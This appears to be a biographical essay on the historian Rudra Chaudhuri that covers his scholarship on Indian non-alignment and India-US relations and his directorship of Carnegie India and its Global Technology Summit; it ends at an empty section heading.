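# Rudra Chaudhuri: from diplomatic historian at King's College London to director of Carnegie India

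## Education and academic career at King's College London, to 2018

Rudra Chaudhuri is a historian of Indian foreign policy who taught at King's College London and then directed Carnegie India, in New Delhi, from 2018 until early 2026. Carnegie India is part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank based in Washington with centres in several countries. The New Delhi centre has become known for its work on technology policy, although Chaudhuri trained in diplomatic history, the study of relations between states, mainly from government archives, letters and interviews with officials.

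Much of his academic work is about how Indian governments behave in crises and how those crises affected non-alignment. Under this policy, which began under India's first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, India joined neither Cold War bloc and judged each issue on its merits. RealClearWorld's *Strategic Autonomy and U.S.-Indian Relations* (2020) describes non-alignment as the overarching principle of Indian foreign policy for decades after independence in 1947.

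### Education and posts

Chaudhuri took his BA at St. Stephen's College, Delhi University, and his MA at the University of Exeter, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's biographical page, *Rudra Chaudhuri*. His PhD is from the Department of War Studies at King's. A research fellowship from the department and an Overseas Research Studentship from the British government helped pay for his research.

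The Society for the Study of Peace and Conflict, an Indian research group that lists Chaudhuri as a doctoral fellow at King's, still has two of his short pieces on its website. One, from June 2006, is about Iran's nuclear programme. The other, from June 2007, is titled "India and the US: Engaged Democracies!", apparently a retort to *Estranged Democracies*, Dennis Kux's 1992 history of relations between the two countries.

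His first teaching post was at the UK Joint Services Command and Staff College, which trains officers of the British armed forces. King's provides the college's academic teaching through its Defence Studies Department, where Chaudhuri held a teaching fellowship on a series of renewed contracts. He moved to the War Studies department at King's in September 2009, according to the biography in *Scholars from King's College deliver a public lecture on Afghanistan*, a British government notice of May 2014. In September 2012 King's split his lectureship between War Studies and the King's India Institute, its centre for studying contemporary India. By 2014 he was also running the master's course in South Asia and Global Security.

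Chaudhuri was promoted to senior lecturer between the summer of 2012, when he was still a lecturer, and May 2014. The Carnegie Endowment's press release of July 2018, *Rudra Chaudhuri Named Next Director of Carnegie India*, describes him as a senior lecturer since 2009, but this treats the two posts as one. He kept his post at King's until 2022, although he was on leave from 2018, when he left for Carnegie India. In February 2024 he became a visiting senior research fellow in his old department.

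### The Diplomatic Academy for South Asia

Alongside his teaching, Chaudhuri did a lot of work for the British government. He and colleagues from War Studies advised British commanders in Afghanistan. He also worked closely with the Foreign Office to direct confidential conferences and workshops on Afghanistan's economic and political future, relations between India and Pakistan, and reconciliation with the Taliban.

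The most lasting result of this connection was the Foreign Office's Diplomatic Academy for South Asia, which he established at King's in 2012 and directed from 2013 to 2022. The Foreign Office was trying to deepen its knowledge of the region at the time. A ministerial speech, *Now is the time to study India to invest in India*, describes a new group of diplomats specialising in India and a new training programme on contemporary India.

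"Academy" is a large word for what was a programme of short courses. They lasted between one and five days, in London or in South Asian capitals, and mixed lectures to the whole group with smaller discussions. The students were Foreign Office staff and officials from elsewhere in the British government who worked on South Asia or were about to be posted there. Academics from War Studies and the India Institute did most of the teaching, with outside experts and practitioners. King's India Institute (2020), in its annual report, lists the subjects:

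- the modern history of the region's states and their relations with one another
- domestic politics and culture
- the part that outside powers play in the region
- business and economic opportunities
- the main policy issues of the day

According to *Executive education*, an undated King's College London page, more than 400 diplomats had taken the course since 2012, along with government analysts. The 2020 report puts the number at over 550 diplomats, or sixty or seventy a year. They included the Foreign Office's political director at the time, a former special representative for Afghanistan and Pakistan, and several heads and deputy heads of British missions in South Asia. These figures come from the university that ran the programme, and they count attendance. Still, they show that Chaudhuri had spent years working for a ministry and teaching serving officials before he took charge of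 a think tank, where such clients and audiences are normal.

### The articles and their method

In his journal articles Chaudhuri usually takes an accepted view of the region's foreign policy and tests it against a single crisis. He reads declassified papers from more than one government alongside memoirs and newspapers of the day, and adds interviews where he can get them. He taught students to work in the same way in a course he led as a visiting professor at Ashoka University, a private university near Delhi. The course used archival sources to revisit the accepted diplomatic histories of India, Pakistan and Afghanistan, and brought in journalists, former diplomats and intelligence chiefs.

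The earliest of the major articles, *Why Culture Matters* (2009), is about the 32-day border war that India lost to China in the autumn of 1962. During the war, Nehru's government asked the United States for military help. Historians and practitioners had long argued that this request amounted to an alliance and ended non-alignment. Chaudhuri compared the published accounts of the war with State Department papers and the correspondence of Indian leaders, and concluded that these leaders asked for American arms but resisted an alliance.

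He attributed their resistance to their beliefs. In doing so he argued against neo-realism, the school of international relations associated with Kenneth Waltz, which holds that threatened states will balance against the stronger power to survive. By that logic, defeat by China should have pushed India into an alliance. Chaudhuri acknowledged that neo-realism is not a theory of any particular state's foreign policy, but he argued that cultural beliefs guided India's decisions in this crisis, rather than the rational case for an alliance.

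The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Historians can show from documents that a government stopped short of an alliance, but it is much harder to show that belief was the reason. Leaders may also keep their distance because they expect an ally to ask for something in return, and they may appeal to principle in either case.

Chaudhuri gave more space to domestic politics in his next account of the same period, *The Limits of Executive Power*, a 2012 article in *India Review*. He argued that powerful figures in the opposition and in Nehru's own party limited Nehru's freedom to decide on alliances. Historians had tended to present the foreign policy of 1947 to 1964 as an expression of Nehru's personality and vision.

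Chaudhuri's *Indian "Strategic Restraint" Revisited* (2018) argues against the widespread cultural explanation that India holds back from using force because its political leaders dislike it, a habit that some scholars trace to the founding of the modern state. The question was topical because in September 2016 a senior politician of India's ruling party had declared restraint passé, and later that month the army had announced strikes against militants across the line that divides Kashmir.

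Chaudhuri's test case was the war with Pakistan in 1965. He found political leaders who were neither uncomfortable with force nor unsure about it. It was the military leadership that tried to temper the more ambitious plans of the prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, which risked a wider war. What restrained India, in his account, was a set of practical pressures:

- limited logistics and military capabilities
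- political contest at home
- international attention, and the need to appear legitimate
- the likely costs of using force, including the danger of escalation

Chaudhuri drew on Indian foreign ministry files, a British defence study of May 1966, memoirs and a long series of CIA reports to the White House, but these sources left gaps. He found no sign that the government gave its service chiefs written orders, and he took India's war aims from the minutes of a meeting on 3 September. He also had to trace several Indian decisions through American cables, which record what foreign officials heard and believed. One war is enough to refute the claim that Indian leaders always shrink from force, but it gives weaker support to a general theory of what restrains them.

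This article and the one on 1962 are in some tension. They do not strictly contradict each other, because one deals with a decision about alliances and the other with a decision about the use of force. But over nine years, the emphasis of his explanations had clearly shifted from what Indian leaders believed to what they were able to do.

### Afghanistan and the Taliban

Chaudhuri needed other sources for his work on Afghanistan, because the war was still going on and the files were closed. He worked with Theo Farrell, a professor in War Studies. In *Campaign Disconnect* (2011), they judged that the NATO-led campaign had made significant operational progress between 2009 and 2011, but that its strategic position remained bleak. According to Carnegie India's list of his publications (*Rudra Chaudhuri*), they identified three obstacles: corruption in the Afghan government, war-weariness in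 NATO countries and the insurgents' safe havens in Pakistan. Better fighting in Afghanistan could not remove any of these, so a political settlement was the obvious next subject to study.

The two men took it up the following year with Anatol Lieven, also of War Studies, and Michael Semple of Harvard, a former deputy to the European Union's special representative for Afghanistan. *Taliban Perspectives on Reconciliation* (2012) draws on interviews with four men in July 2012, each questioned separately for several hours. Two had been a minister and a deputy minister in the Taliban government. The third was a former mujahideen commander who had negotiated for the Taliban, and the fourth was an Afghan mediator with long experience of dealing with them. The paper reports what the four men said. Farrell wrote when presenting it that he and his colleagues had kept their own opinions out of the main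 text.

The interviews suggested a more pragmatic movement than the Taliban's public statements did. The Royal United Services Institute, the London defence think tank that published the paper, summarised the main findings in *Taliban 'open' to a ceasefire and 'willing to accept US military presence'*. According to the four men, the Taliban would consider a ceasefire as part of a general settlement. They would also accept American forces at five bases until 2024, provided nobody used the bases to attack Iran or Pakistan. They would renounce al-Qaeda if their leader, Mullah Omar, ordered it after an agreement. But they would not negotiate with President Hamid Karzai, and they saw accepting the existing Afghan constitution as close to surrender.

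Four interviews are a narrow base for conclusions about a whole movement, and men who favour talks are more likely to agree to meet foreign academics. The interviewees themselves said that any deal would need Mullah Omar's endorsement, and no Taliban leader had publicly supported a ceasefire. Taliban officials soon denied that the interviews had taken place, according to People's World, an American left-wing news site. The denial proves little, since a movement at war has reasons to hide its contacts, but it does show that the leadership was far from willing to endorse the paper's claims in public.

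### The Emergency and an unfinished book

Chaudhuri again used archival sources for *Re-reading the Indian Emergency* (2018), his article on the period from June 1975 to March 1977 when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government suspended fundamental rights and the security services could make arrests without explanation. He drew on declassified papers from the Indian, American and British national archives and a survey of more than 300 newspaper articles. He presented the article as the first contribution to the diplomatic history of the Emergency. That claim needs slight qualification because *'Smugglers of Truth'* (Anderson and Clibbens, 2018) had treated the Emergency as a global event a few months earlier, although it focused on the contest between the Indian state and its opponents for the support of Indians abroad rather than on the conduct of governments, which was Chaudhuri's subject.

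He later summarised the research for the Indian news site ThePrint in *West read Emergency wrong. India's democracy mattered little to US, UK, Russia*. In London, Foreign Office notes recorded that India had moved irrevocably towards authoritarian rule, yet the Labour government's internal policy was "business as usual". Moscow backed Gandhi openly. In Washington, the State Department called the Emergency an internal Indian matter, and Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, told his new ambassador that the less he heard about India, the happier he would be. Hostile newspaper coverage kept Indian envoys busy with protests but had little effect on policy.

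In July 1975, American intelligence analysts correctly expected Gandhi to stay in power for at least a year. They also expected her Congress party to win whenever she called an election, but it lost in 1977.

By the end of 1976 the United States was withholding loans to India, and its officials were openly calling the country a police state, which might seem to count against Chaudhuri's thesis. He attributes the change to Gandhi's repeated accusations that the CIA was trying to bring her down. The timing supports his explanation, because the arrests and censorship had been going on for more than a year by then.

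Chaudhuri meant to turn this work into a book. An Ashoka University biography, written while he was on leave from King's, describes him as writing a global history of the Emergency. The bookseller Abbey's author note for *War and Peace in Contemporary India*, his 2022 edited collection from Routledge, does the same. The Carnegie Endowment's 2026 biography still does not list the Emergency book. It lists the edited collection and *Forged in Crisis*, his own history of India's relations with the United States.

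## Forged in Crisis: his history of India's relations with the United States

Chaudhuri spent eight years on *Forged in Crisis*, which the London publisher Hurst brought out in December 2013. Oxford University Press and HarperCollins followed with editions in 2014. The book examines how India negotiated in a series of crises, from the Korean War in 1950 to the nuclear agreement of 2008.

Forged in Crisis rejects the view that India and the United States were "estranged democracies", in Dennis Kux's phrase. In a passage from his conclusion reprinted by the website South Asian Voices, Chaudhuri called the relationship the most comprehensive that India had had with any country since independence. Ram Mashru, reviewing the book for the LSE Review of Books, noted that there were plausible grounds for Kux's phrase. Many people took India for a Soviet sympathiser during the Cold War, and India resented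 American arms sales to Pakistan. On the estrangement view, relations improved only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

He also wanted to defend non-alignment against its critics. Some had called it a form of communism or a kind of post-colonial pacifism, and in March 2013 *The Economist* urged India to give it up as out of date. Others, as Meera Kumar describes in Gateway House's *The case for non-alignment* (2014), thought the talk of autonomy was a pretence that helped India get economic and military aid.

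### Ideas and interests

Chaudhuri argues that Indian leaders pursued ideas and interests together. They wanted American money, weapons and technology, but they also wanted to decide for themselves what India would do in return. Nehru called this "engagement without entanglement". In 1948 he said he was anxious to avoid any dependence on the United States, because the Americans had a way of getting their pound of flesh. Myra MacDonald, a former Reuters journalist, quotes the remark in *US-India* (2014), her review of the book.

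The title refers to Chaudhuri's further argument that the agreements of the 2000s were possible only because the two countries had already dealt with each other in a series of crises and had gradually come to understand each other's motives. The files can show that India behaved consistently. His claim about cause is much harder to prove, because the files may not show that Washington learnt anything from India's behaviour.

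### Korea and the war with China

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, India condemned the invasion and supported the UN Security Council's call for withdrawal. It sent a medical unit but no combat troops (Pillay, 2025, *India's Forgotten Role in the Korean Armistice*). Chaudhuri thinks India's part in ending the war has received too little recognition. According to Gateway House, he also shows that Nehru would accept badly needed American food in these early years only on terms of mutual advantage, which baffled officials in Washington.

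The war with China in 1962 was a harder test, because India was losing. China attacked on 20 October. Before the end of the month, Nehru asked for American arms, and the American ambassador, John Kenneth Galbraith, assured him that President Kennedy would not make India join an alliance in return. By 2 November, American aircraft were making eight flights a day into Calcutta, each carrying twenty tonnes of supplies, according to the Indian opinion site DailyO.

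The two governments put the arrangement in writing on 14 November. The supplies were for defence against China. American observers could watch how India used them, and India would return any it no longer needed. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange records no other conditions, so at this stage the aid did not depend on Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claimed.

Five days later, with the front collapsing, Nehru wrote to Kennedy twice in one day. The website History in Pieces prints both letters. In the second, he asked for at least twelve squadrons of supersonic fighters, a radar system and two squadrons of B-47 bombers. Indian crews would fly the bombers after training in the United States. Americans would operate the fighters and radar until Indians could take over. The American crews would protect Indian cities and, if possible, join air battles against the Chinese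 over India. Nehru added that territorial quarrels within the subcontinent had no relevance to the Chinese invasion, evidently to keep Kashmir out of the discussion.

This letter is awkward for Chaudhuri, because a government that asks foreign pilots to fight in its airspace is already close to an alliance, even if it doesn't call it one. He interprets the war as a clash between "a repertoire of older habits and styles and the harsher realities of the time", a line that Aniruddh Mohan quotes in his 2015 review, also titled *Forged in Crisis*, for the journal *Strategic Analysis*. The line describes Nehru's position well enough, but it leaves open what would have remained of non-alignment if Kennedy had sent the squadrons. Kennedy never had to decide, because China declared a ceasefire within days.

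India then wanted long-term military aid, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, saw a chance to settle the Kashmir dispute. Under their pressure, India and Pakistan held six rounds of talks between December 1962 and May 1963. Before the Calcutta round, Kennedy wrote to Nehru urging him to compromise. The State Department sent the letter in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India*.

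In mid-April Galbraith spent an hour and a half with Nehru and proposed dividing the Kashmir Valley between the two countries. His report, *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the Department of State*, describes Nehru shouting and pounding the table. Nehru complained that Kashmir would have been easier to settle if it had not become mixed up with arms aid. Galbraith replied that the two could not be separated. Nehru said that he too would prefer a vote in Kashmir, but when Galbraith offered to report this to Washington, Nehru backed away, saying his cabinet and the Kashmir government would have to approve.

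About ten days later, on 25 April, Kennedy gave way. He told his advisers that the United States should not put relations with India at risk by holding back aid too long in the hope of leverage over Kashmir. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, recorded the reasons in a *Memorandum for the Record* (1963): the prospects for a settlement were declining, and it was hard to see how to stop Communist China without India. In October American officials told Pakistan's foreign minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, that a limited programme of arms aid to India would go ahead, according to another State Department telegram (1963).

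Nehru had won on the principle but did not get the money he wanted. India hoped for $1.6 billion over three years, while Kennedy had in mind a minimum of $300 million from the United States and Britain together. Nehru succeeded partly because he was firm, but also because the leverage Kennedy was giving up had not worked and Kennedy wanted India's help against China.

In Kux's less sympathetic account, which Rediff (2006) relayed from a newspaper report, Nehru seized on an excuse to end the Western initiatives. Galbraith thought Nehru was angry less at the pressure than at seeing his vague talk of a settlement turned into concessions he did not want to make. This is compatible with Chaudhuri's version, since Nehru could sincerely object to the condition and still be glad of a reason to stop talking about Kashmir.

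### 1971 and 1998

In August 1971 Indira Gandhi's government signed a twenty-year treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union. The treaty assured India of military and diplomatic support in a war with Pakistan, as Bishoyi explains in *Role of the United States in the 1971 War*. President Nixon was leaning towards Pakistan, which was helping him establish relations with China.

Chaudhuri sees India's 1971 treaty with the Soviet Union as protection against American and Chinese intervention in the coming war with Pakistan, and argues that Indira Gandhi's instinct for non-alignment remained close to Nehru's. His best evidence is that India did not become a Soviet satellite after the war. It resumed its dealings with the United States and carried out its first nuclear test in 1974. But a twenty-year treaty with one superpower is hard to reconcile with a policy of joining neither bloc, and a definition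 of non-alignment that allows such a treaty would seem to exclude very little.

India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998, and the United States responded with sanctions. Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, said the tests won India "serious, sustained, and respectful attention" of a kind Indians felt they had never had before. Negotiations between the Clinton administration and Atal Bihari Vajpayee's government still failed. Mashru, summarizing the book, says this was mainly because the Americans did not respect India's bargaining position.

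### The request for troops in Iraq, 2003

Reviewers singled out the chapter on Iraq. Chaudhuri had interviewed several of the people involved, including Vajpayee's national security adviser Brajesh Mishra and the American defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld. The Wire (2016) later described the episode in detail and quoted him.

In April 2003 the Indian parliament unanimously deplored the American-led invasion of Iraq. In early May, after President Bush had announced the end of major fighting, the Americans asked Mishra for an army division to help occupy the country. The division would have had 17,000 to 20,000 soldiers, probably stationed in the Kurdish north.

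The government was divided. The deputy prime minister, L.K. Advani, and the finance minister, Jaswant Singh, wanted to send troops, and senior army officers were ready to go. The foreign ministry thought that it was not in India's interest. On 2 June Vajpayee listed five questions in public:

- Why did the Americans want Indian forces?
- Would the troops have to keep order, and use force if there was a revolt?
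- How long would they stay?
- What was the plan for Iraq?
- Who would command them?

Advani went to Washington soon afterwards and gave Vice President Cheney some encouragement. While there, he called opponents of deployment uninformed, according to Dawn's *Advani defends sending of troops* (2003). Rumsfeld told Chaudhuri that after this visit the Americans had little doubt that India was on board.

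Vajpayee, meanwhile, was collecting objections to sending troops. He met Sonia Gandhi, the leader of the opposition Congress party, who was against it, and then consulted his coalition partners. He also moved the decision from the five-member cabinet committee on security to the full cabinet, where most ministers were opposed. On 14 July the cabinet took about ten minutes to decide against sending troops and 45 minutes to draft the press note. In the note, the government avoided a direct refusal and said India could consider sending troops if there were an explicit UN mandate. It repeated this position to parliament in *Deployment of Indian Troops in Iraq* (2003).

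Vajpayee's foreign minister, Yashwant Sinha, told The Wire that Vajpayee had made up his mind weeks or even months before India informed the Americans. Chaudhuri agreed that Vajpayee was against intervention throughout, but he thought Mishra had been open to it for about a month and had turned against it by the end of May. If Vajpayee had already decided, some of the public hesitation was a way of handling the Americans and his own colleagues. This fits "engagement without entanglement" well, and Vajpayee said that India was following an honest non-aligned policy.

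Domestic politics explains the result at least as well. Parliament had condemned the war, Congress insisted on UN command, and a small poll found that 69 per cent of urban Indians opposed sending troops. A commentator in Dawn credited Congress with the decision. The demand for a UN mandate was not a fixed principle. The strategic analyst C. Raja Mohan pointed out at the time that India had never sought one when it used force in its own neighbourhood. India might well have sent the division if Advani had been prime minister, and that possibility is hard to reconcile with the book's account of a consistent Indian approach.

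### The nuclear agreement and the reviews

The nuclear agreement is Chaudhuri's best example of India getting what it wanted. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced it in 2005, and the two governments completed it in 2008. India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five nuclear-weapon states. The agreement let India keep its weapons programme while trading with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that control nuclear exports.

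Chaudhuri thinks the negotiations survived because officials on both sides had developed some trust. Another possible explanation is that Bush was responding more to India's weight in the world than to anything the two countries had learnt in Korea or Kashmir, since he argued that international institutions had to change to reflect India's "central and growing role".

The reviews were mostly warm. Mashru thought that Chaudhuri had emphatically succeeded in rehabilitating non-alignment. Hurst's page for the book quotes praise from the *Financial Times* and the journals *Survival* and *Asian Affairs*, though publishers select favourable quotes. It also quotes Theo Farrell, who was Chaudhuri's co-author and head of department. In April 2014 Chaudhuri presented the book in Washington at the Carnegie Endowment event *A Complicated Arrangement*, four years before he joined the organisation. The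 discussant was George Perkovich, who had written a history of India's nuclear bomb.

MacDonald's review is a better test of the argument. She accepted that Indian policy had been remarkably consistent, but thought Chaudhuri had unintentionally portrayed a ruthless country. In her reading, India presented itself as a victim while pursuing its own interests, and won virtually every policy argument with the United States. Washington was disappointed each time because it had expected too much. She advised American officials to reexamine what their efforts to woo India had achieved.

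"Virtually every" is an exaggeration, given how little of the $1.6 billion Kennedy was prepared to offer. But the repeated disappointment she describes is a serious problem for Chaudhuri's causal claim. If each crisis had taught the two governments to understand each other, the Americans should have become better at predicting what India would do. But they expected concessions on Kashmir in 1963, and forty years later Rumsfeld expected an Indian division in Iraq. Chaudhuri's own interview with Rumsfeld is some of the best evidence that the Americans had not learned from the earlier crises.

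### Another account of non-alignment

The historian Swapna Kona Nayudu, who took her PhD in the same department at King's, War Studies, disagrees with Chaudhuri about what non-alignment was. Her later book, *The Nehru Years*, covers 1947 to 1964. In its *Introduction* (2025) she complains that people understand non-alignment vaguely and inaccurately, and Chaudhuri would agree. Both deny that it was passive or that it simply ended with the war of 1962.

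In an interview with Rohan Venkat, *Swapna Kona Nayudu on Non-Alignment as Civil Disobedience and Nehru's Blind Spots*, Nayudu, however, describes non-alignment as anti-imperial politics that began in the late nineteenth century, not as a product of the Cold War. Nehru drew on Gandhi's methods of negotiation and on the poet Rabindranath Tagore's ideas about Asia. She compares non-alignment to civil disobedience because India took an active part in international society while rejecting its division into blocs. Chaudhuri, by contrast, is mostly interested in how India used non-alignment to deal with one powerful country, the United States.

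Their choice of cases partly explains this difference. Both discuss Korea, but Nayudu's other cases are Suez, Hungary and the Congo. India was slow to respond to the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 and reluctant to alienate Moscow, and Nayudu sees non-alignment beginning to break down there. A book about relations with Washington can easily leave out a failure of this kind. Nayudu calls non-alignment a failed political project, although she thinks historians spend too much time trying to date the failure.

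They also disagree about what came after Nehru. Nayudu thinks Nehru's policy faded into a completely different one under Indira Gandhi, while Chaudhuri follows a single approach from Nehru to Manmohan Singh. The 1971 treaty supports Nayudu's view. Chaudhuri can point to India's habit of taking American help while refusing American conditions, which outlasted Nehru. But many governments would do the same if they could, with or without a doctrine of non-alignment.

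### "Never be an ally"

Chaudhuri ended the book by predicting that India "will never be an ally of the US". He wrote that the two countries should expect temporary disagreements on many issues, but that their relationship had become elastic enough to survive them. When the book appeared, they were already in a dispute over Devyani Khobragade, an Indian consular official in New York accused of underpaying her maid. American police had arrested and strip-searched her in December 2013. The two governments partly settled the dispute within weeks.

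The tariff dispute of 2025 was far more serious. In August the United States raised its tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 per cent, half of it a penalty for India's purchases of Russian oil. Ylli Bajraktari and Dhruva Jaishankar argue for closer cooperation in *A U.S.-India Partnership for the AI Age* (2026), but acknowledge that the tariffs and "other slights" rankled political leaders on both sides. The two governments announced an interim trade agreement in February 2026, which seemed to support Chaudhuri's optimism.

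India and the United States had still not signed their trade deal by early December. The Week reported in June that US Supreme Court rulings on tariffs had complicated the terms (*US, India on cusp of trade deal*, 2026). In early November the White House listed India among the trade deals President Trump had "secured", although the deal was unsigned (IANS, *White House lists India among trade deals 'secured' by Trump*, 2026). Later that month India's commerce secretary, Rajesh Agrawal, said the pact would have to wait for a new American tariff framework (webindia123, *India-US trade deal signing awaits new US tariff framework, says Commerce Secretary*, 2026). An Indian minister was already praising a proposed cut in duties from 25 to 17 per cent (Hindustan Times, *'Excellent trade deal with US'*, 2026). A further three days of talks had ended by 3 December (Nagaland Post, 2026).

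The prediction that India would never be an ally has held, but it was the safer one, since India had turned down alliances for more than sixty years. The prediction that the relationship would survive disputes has also held so far. The two governments kept negotiating and had resolved most of the major issues by mid-November, according to INDIA New England News' *India-U.S. Trade Agreement Nears Completion as Tariff Uncertainty Delays Signing* (2026).

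There is less support for his explanation that long experience of each other makes the two countries resilient. India wants the agreement to protect its exports from high American tariffs and to gain an edge over its Asian competitors, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India-US Trade Pact and Tariffs* (2026). Outlook India's *A Tariff Advantage, Not Yet A Trade Deal* (2026) reports that India has been pressing for better terms than Vietnam and Bangladesh, and that access to India's own markets, especially for farm goods, was still under negotiation in November. India's trade interests would be reason enough to keep negotiating, even with a government it did not trust.

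## Director of Carnegie India from 2018, and the turn to technology policy

On 3 July 2018, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace announced that Chaudhuri, then known as a historian of war and diplomacy, would run its New Delhi centre. He succeeded the centre's first director, C. Raja Mohan, who left to head the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore. William J. Burns, then the Endowment's president, said Chaudhuri represented "the very best of the next generation of Indian scholars" and hoped to strengthen and enlarge the centre with him. Chaudhuri said he looked forward to working with colleagues across Carnegie's global network at an important moment for India. Neither man mentioned technology in the statements the Endowment published that day.

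### The centre he took over

Technology was nonetheless part of the director's job. Carnegie India opened in April 2016 with three subjects: the politics and economics of Indian reform, the country's foreign and security policy, and the effect of technology and innovation on its development and its relations with other states. The Carnegie Endowment's *Announcing the Launch of Carnegie India* (2016), issued that January, had listed all three. A committee of Indian and international donors, chaired by a former Indian ambassador to Washington and a former American ambassador to Delhi, supported the new centre.

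Mohan's team soon took up the third subject. In December 2016 it held the first Global Technology Summit, a two-day conference in Bengaluru, the centre of India's technology industry. The theme was India's digital economy, according to Carnegie India's *2016 Global Technology Summit* (2016). Carnegie India also set up a Technology Forum to bring innovators and policymakers closer together.

The second summit, in December 2017, opened with a session on "technology diplomacy", or negotiation between states over access to technology, joint development, standards and export rules. Mohan chaired it. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit 2017 Agenda* (2017) lists the speakers as S. Jaishankar, then the top civil servant in India's foreign ministry, and the Japanese ambassador. Carnegie India was therefore already using the term before Chaudhuri arrived, and it later appeared in his biography.

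### Borders and wars

His own research took longer to change. In July 2019, a year after his appointment, the online magazine ChinaFile listed his fields as the diplomatic history of South Asia and contemporary security issues. It mentioned his planned book on the Emergency and a large project mapping violence and infrastructure on India's borders. It did not mention technology, although he had already hosted a technology summit.

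The border project seems to have grown out of work he began at King's. The British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, lists him as the principal investigator of two studies of the Line of Control, which divides Indian from Pakistani Kashmir. The first study, described in the Academy's *Mapping Borders*, aimed to create the first open data set of ceasefire violations there. Serious violations in 2016 had raised fears of escalation between two nuclear powers, but academics and Foreign Office officials had no data to help them judge the danger and did not know what each side counted as a violation.

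The second study used surveys and other methods to find out how the violence affected communities along the line and their access to development, according to the British Academy's *Living on the Line of Control*. Chaudhuri also presented the border data to members of the Royal Society for Asian Affairs in a webinar, *The Grammar of Violence along the India/Pakistan Border*.

This was a change of method for Chaudhuri, who had mostly worked from government files. Counting incidents can show when and where violence rises, which diplomatic papers often can't. But a count depends on who reports the incidents, and each army has an interest in blaming the other.

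*War and Peace in Contemporary India*, his edited volume, belongs to his older field. It began as a special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, with articles on episodes from the Second World War to the Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan in 1999. Chaudhuri's own article is about the 1965 war, which he had earlier studied mainly from the Indian side. This time he examined the assumptions of Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan:

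- Kashmir was ready to rebel.
- India had no appetite for war after its defeat by China in 1962.
- Pakistan had to act soon, because Indian arms imports would make a conventional war pointless by the end of the decade.
- The United States and Britain would keep India's retaliation under control.

Chaudhuri (2019) wrote in *War & Peace in Contemporary India* that Ayub Khan was wrong on all four. In the same issue, the historian Paul McGarr found that American pressure on India had failed in 1962, much as Chaudhuri had argued in *Forged in Crisis*.

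Routledge reprinted the special issue as a book, usually dated 2022, though Carnegie India's page gives 30 November 2021. The contents were more than two years old by then, so the author's note is better evidence of Chaudhuri's work at the time. In it, Routledge describes him as working on contemporary security issues "and increasingly on the future of technology diplomacy".

By September 2023 the description of his research had changed again. The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, published a list of his research subjects for an event at which he was master of ceremonies. Diplomatic history still came first, but the list also included emerging technologies and digital public infrastructure, the shared digital systems, such as those for identity and payments, on which governments and firms build services.

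Chaudhuri's biographies suggest that the change came between the middle of 2019 and the end of 2021. They are a rough guide, because organisations copy them from one another and often leave them unchanged for years. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace still had the 2023 wording on its website after he left.

Chaudhuri's publications also turned to technology policy. *Living in a Fragmented World* (Chaudhuri and Joseph, 2024) examines how India treats data and how this relates to sovereignty. It appeared in March 2024 in *India Review*, where he had written about Nehru's domestic opponents twelve years earlier. He continued to write on security, and published a commentary on India's airstrikes in Pakistan in May 2025.

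### How the Global Technology Summit works

Carnegie India convenes the Global Technology Summit, and India's foreign ministry, the Ministry of External Affairs, co-hosts it. The ministry's role has grown. In 2016 Carnegie India described the event only as "supported" by the ministry. By December 2021 the Indian embassy in Sofia was calling it one of the ministry's four flagship annual conferences (*Global Technology Summit*, 2021). A year later the Indian High Commission in Canberra was calling it India's flagship event on "Geotechnology" (*Global Technology Summit 2022*, 2022).

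The participants are mostly ministers and officials, company executives, academics, entrepreneurs and people from civil society groups. According to the organisers' own report, Carnegie India's *GTS 2025 Report* (2025), the April 2025 summit had 98 speakers and more than 180 participants in closed sessions, and 2,002 people attended in person, the most so far.

The public sessions are speeches, panels and interviews. In 2025, for example, Chaudhuri interviewed Jaishankar, who had become foreign minister in 2019. The closed sessions are off the record, and some are "Track 1.5" dialogues, in which officials and outside experts talk informally. Two such dialogues in 2025 were between India and the United States, on AI infrastructure and on the supply of pharmaceutical ingredients. At another closed session, participants suggested ideas for the AI summit India was to host in 2026.

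A smaller Innovation Dialogue has also run since 2024, with more technical discussions for engineers, start-ups, investors and officials. The first, in Bengaluru that October, consisted mainly of closed workshops and roundtables, according to Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2024* (2024). ThePrint carried a report that it focused on digital public infrastructure and AI.

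AI was a minor topic at first. The 2017 programme covered the risk that algorithms would discriminate, but it focused more on payments, start-ups, electric vehicles and smart cities. Chaudhuri's first summit, in December 2018, was about balancing innovation with regulation. It included a student workshop on AI and a discussion of AI in everyday life, according to Carnegie India's *2018 Global Technology Summit* (2018).

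The summit's theme in 2019 was data. One panel discussed how to govern machines that make decisions on their own, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee spoke about AI by video. Chaudhuri chaired the session on data flows between countries, with speakers from the European Commission, the American embassy and Facebook. Carnegie India's *2019 Global Technology Summit* (2019) lists these sessions and others on 5G networks, drones and pandemics.

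The summit then focused more openly on relations between states. According to BloombergQuint's *Carnegie India's Global Technology Summit Will Shape Policy Recommendations For India's Role* (2020), a paid promotion, geopolitical constraints dictate which technologies a country develops or adopts. The 2022 theme was "Geopolitics of Technology", and by then the main event had moved to New Delhi after two years online. AI was one of several topics on the second day, alongside semiconductors and the commercial use of space, according to the Embassy of India, Lima's *Global Technology Summit 2022* (2022).

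By 2025 AI was far more prominent. Participants discussed export controls on AI chips, the effect of AI on jobs, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models had shown that developers could compete with limited resources. The tenth summit met in December 2026, after Chaudhuri had left. Prokerala's *India to host 10th edition of Global Technology Summit from Dec 2* (2026) reported that "AI at scale" came first among its four themes. Jaishankar said there that AI would reshape the global order, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026).

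### Sharing a platform with the ministry

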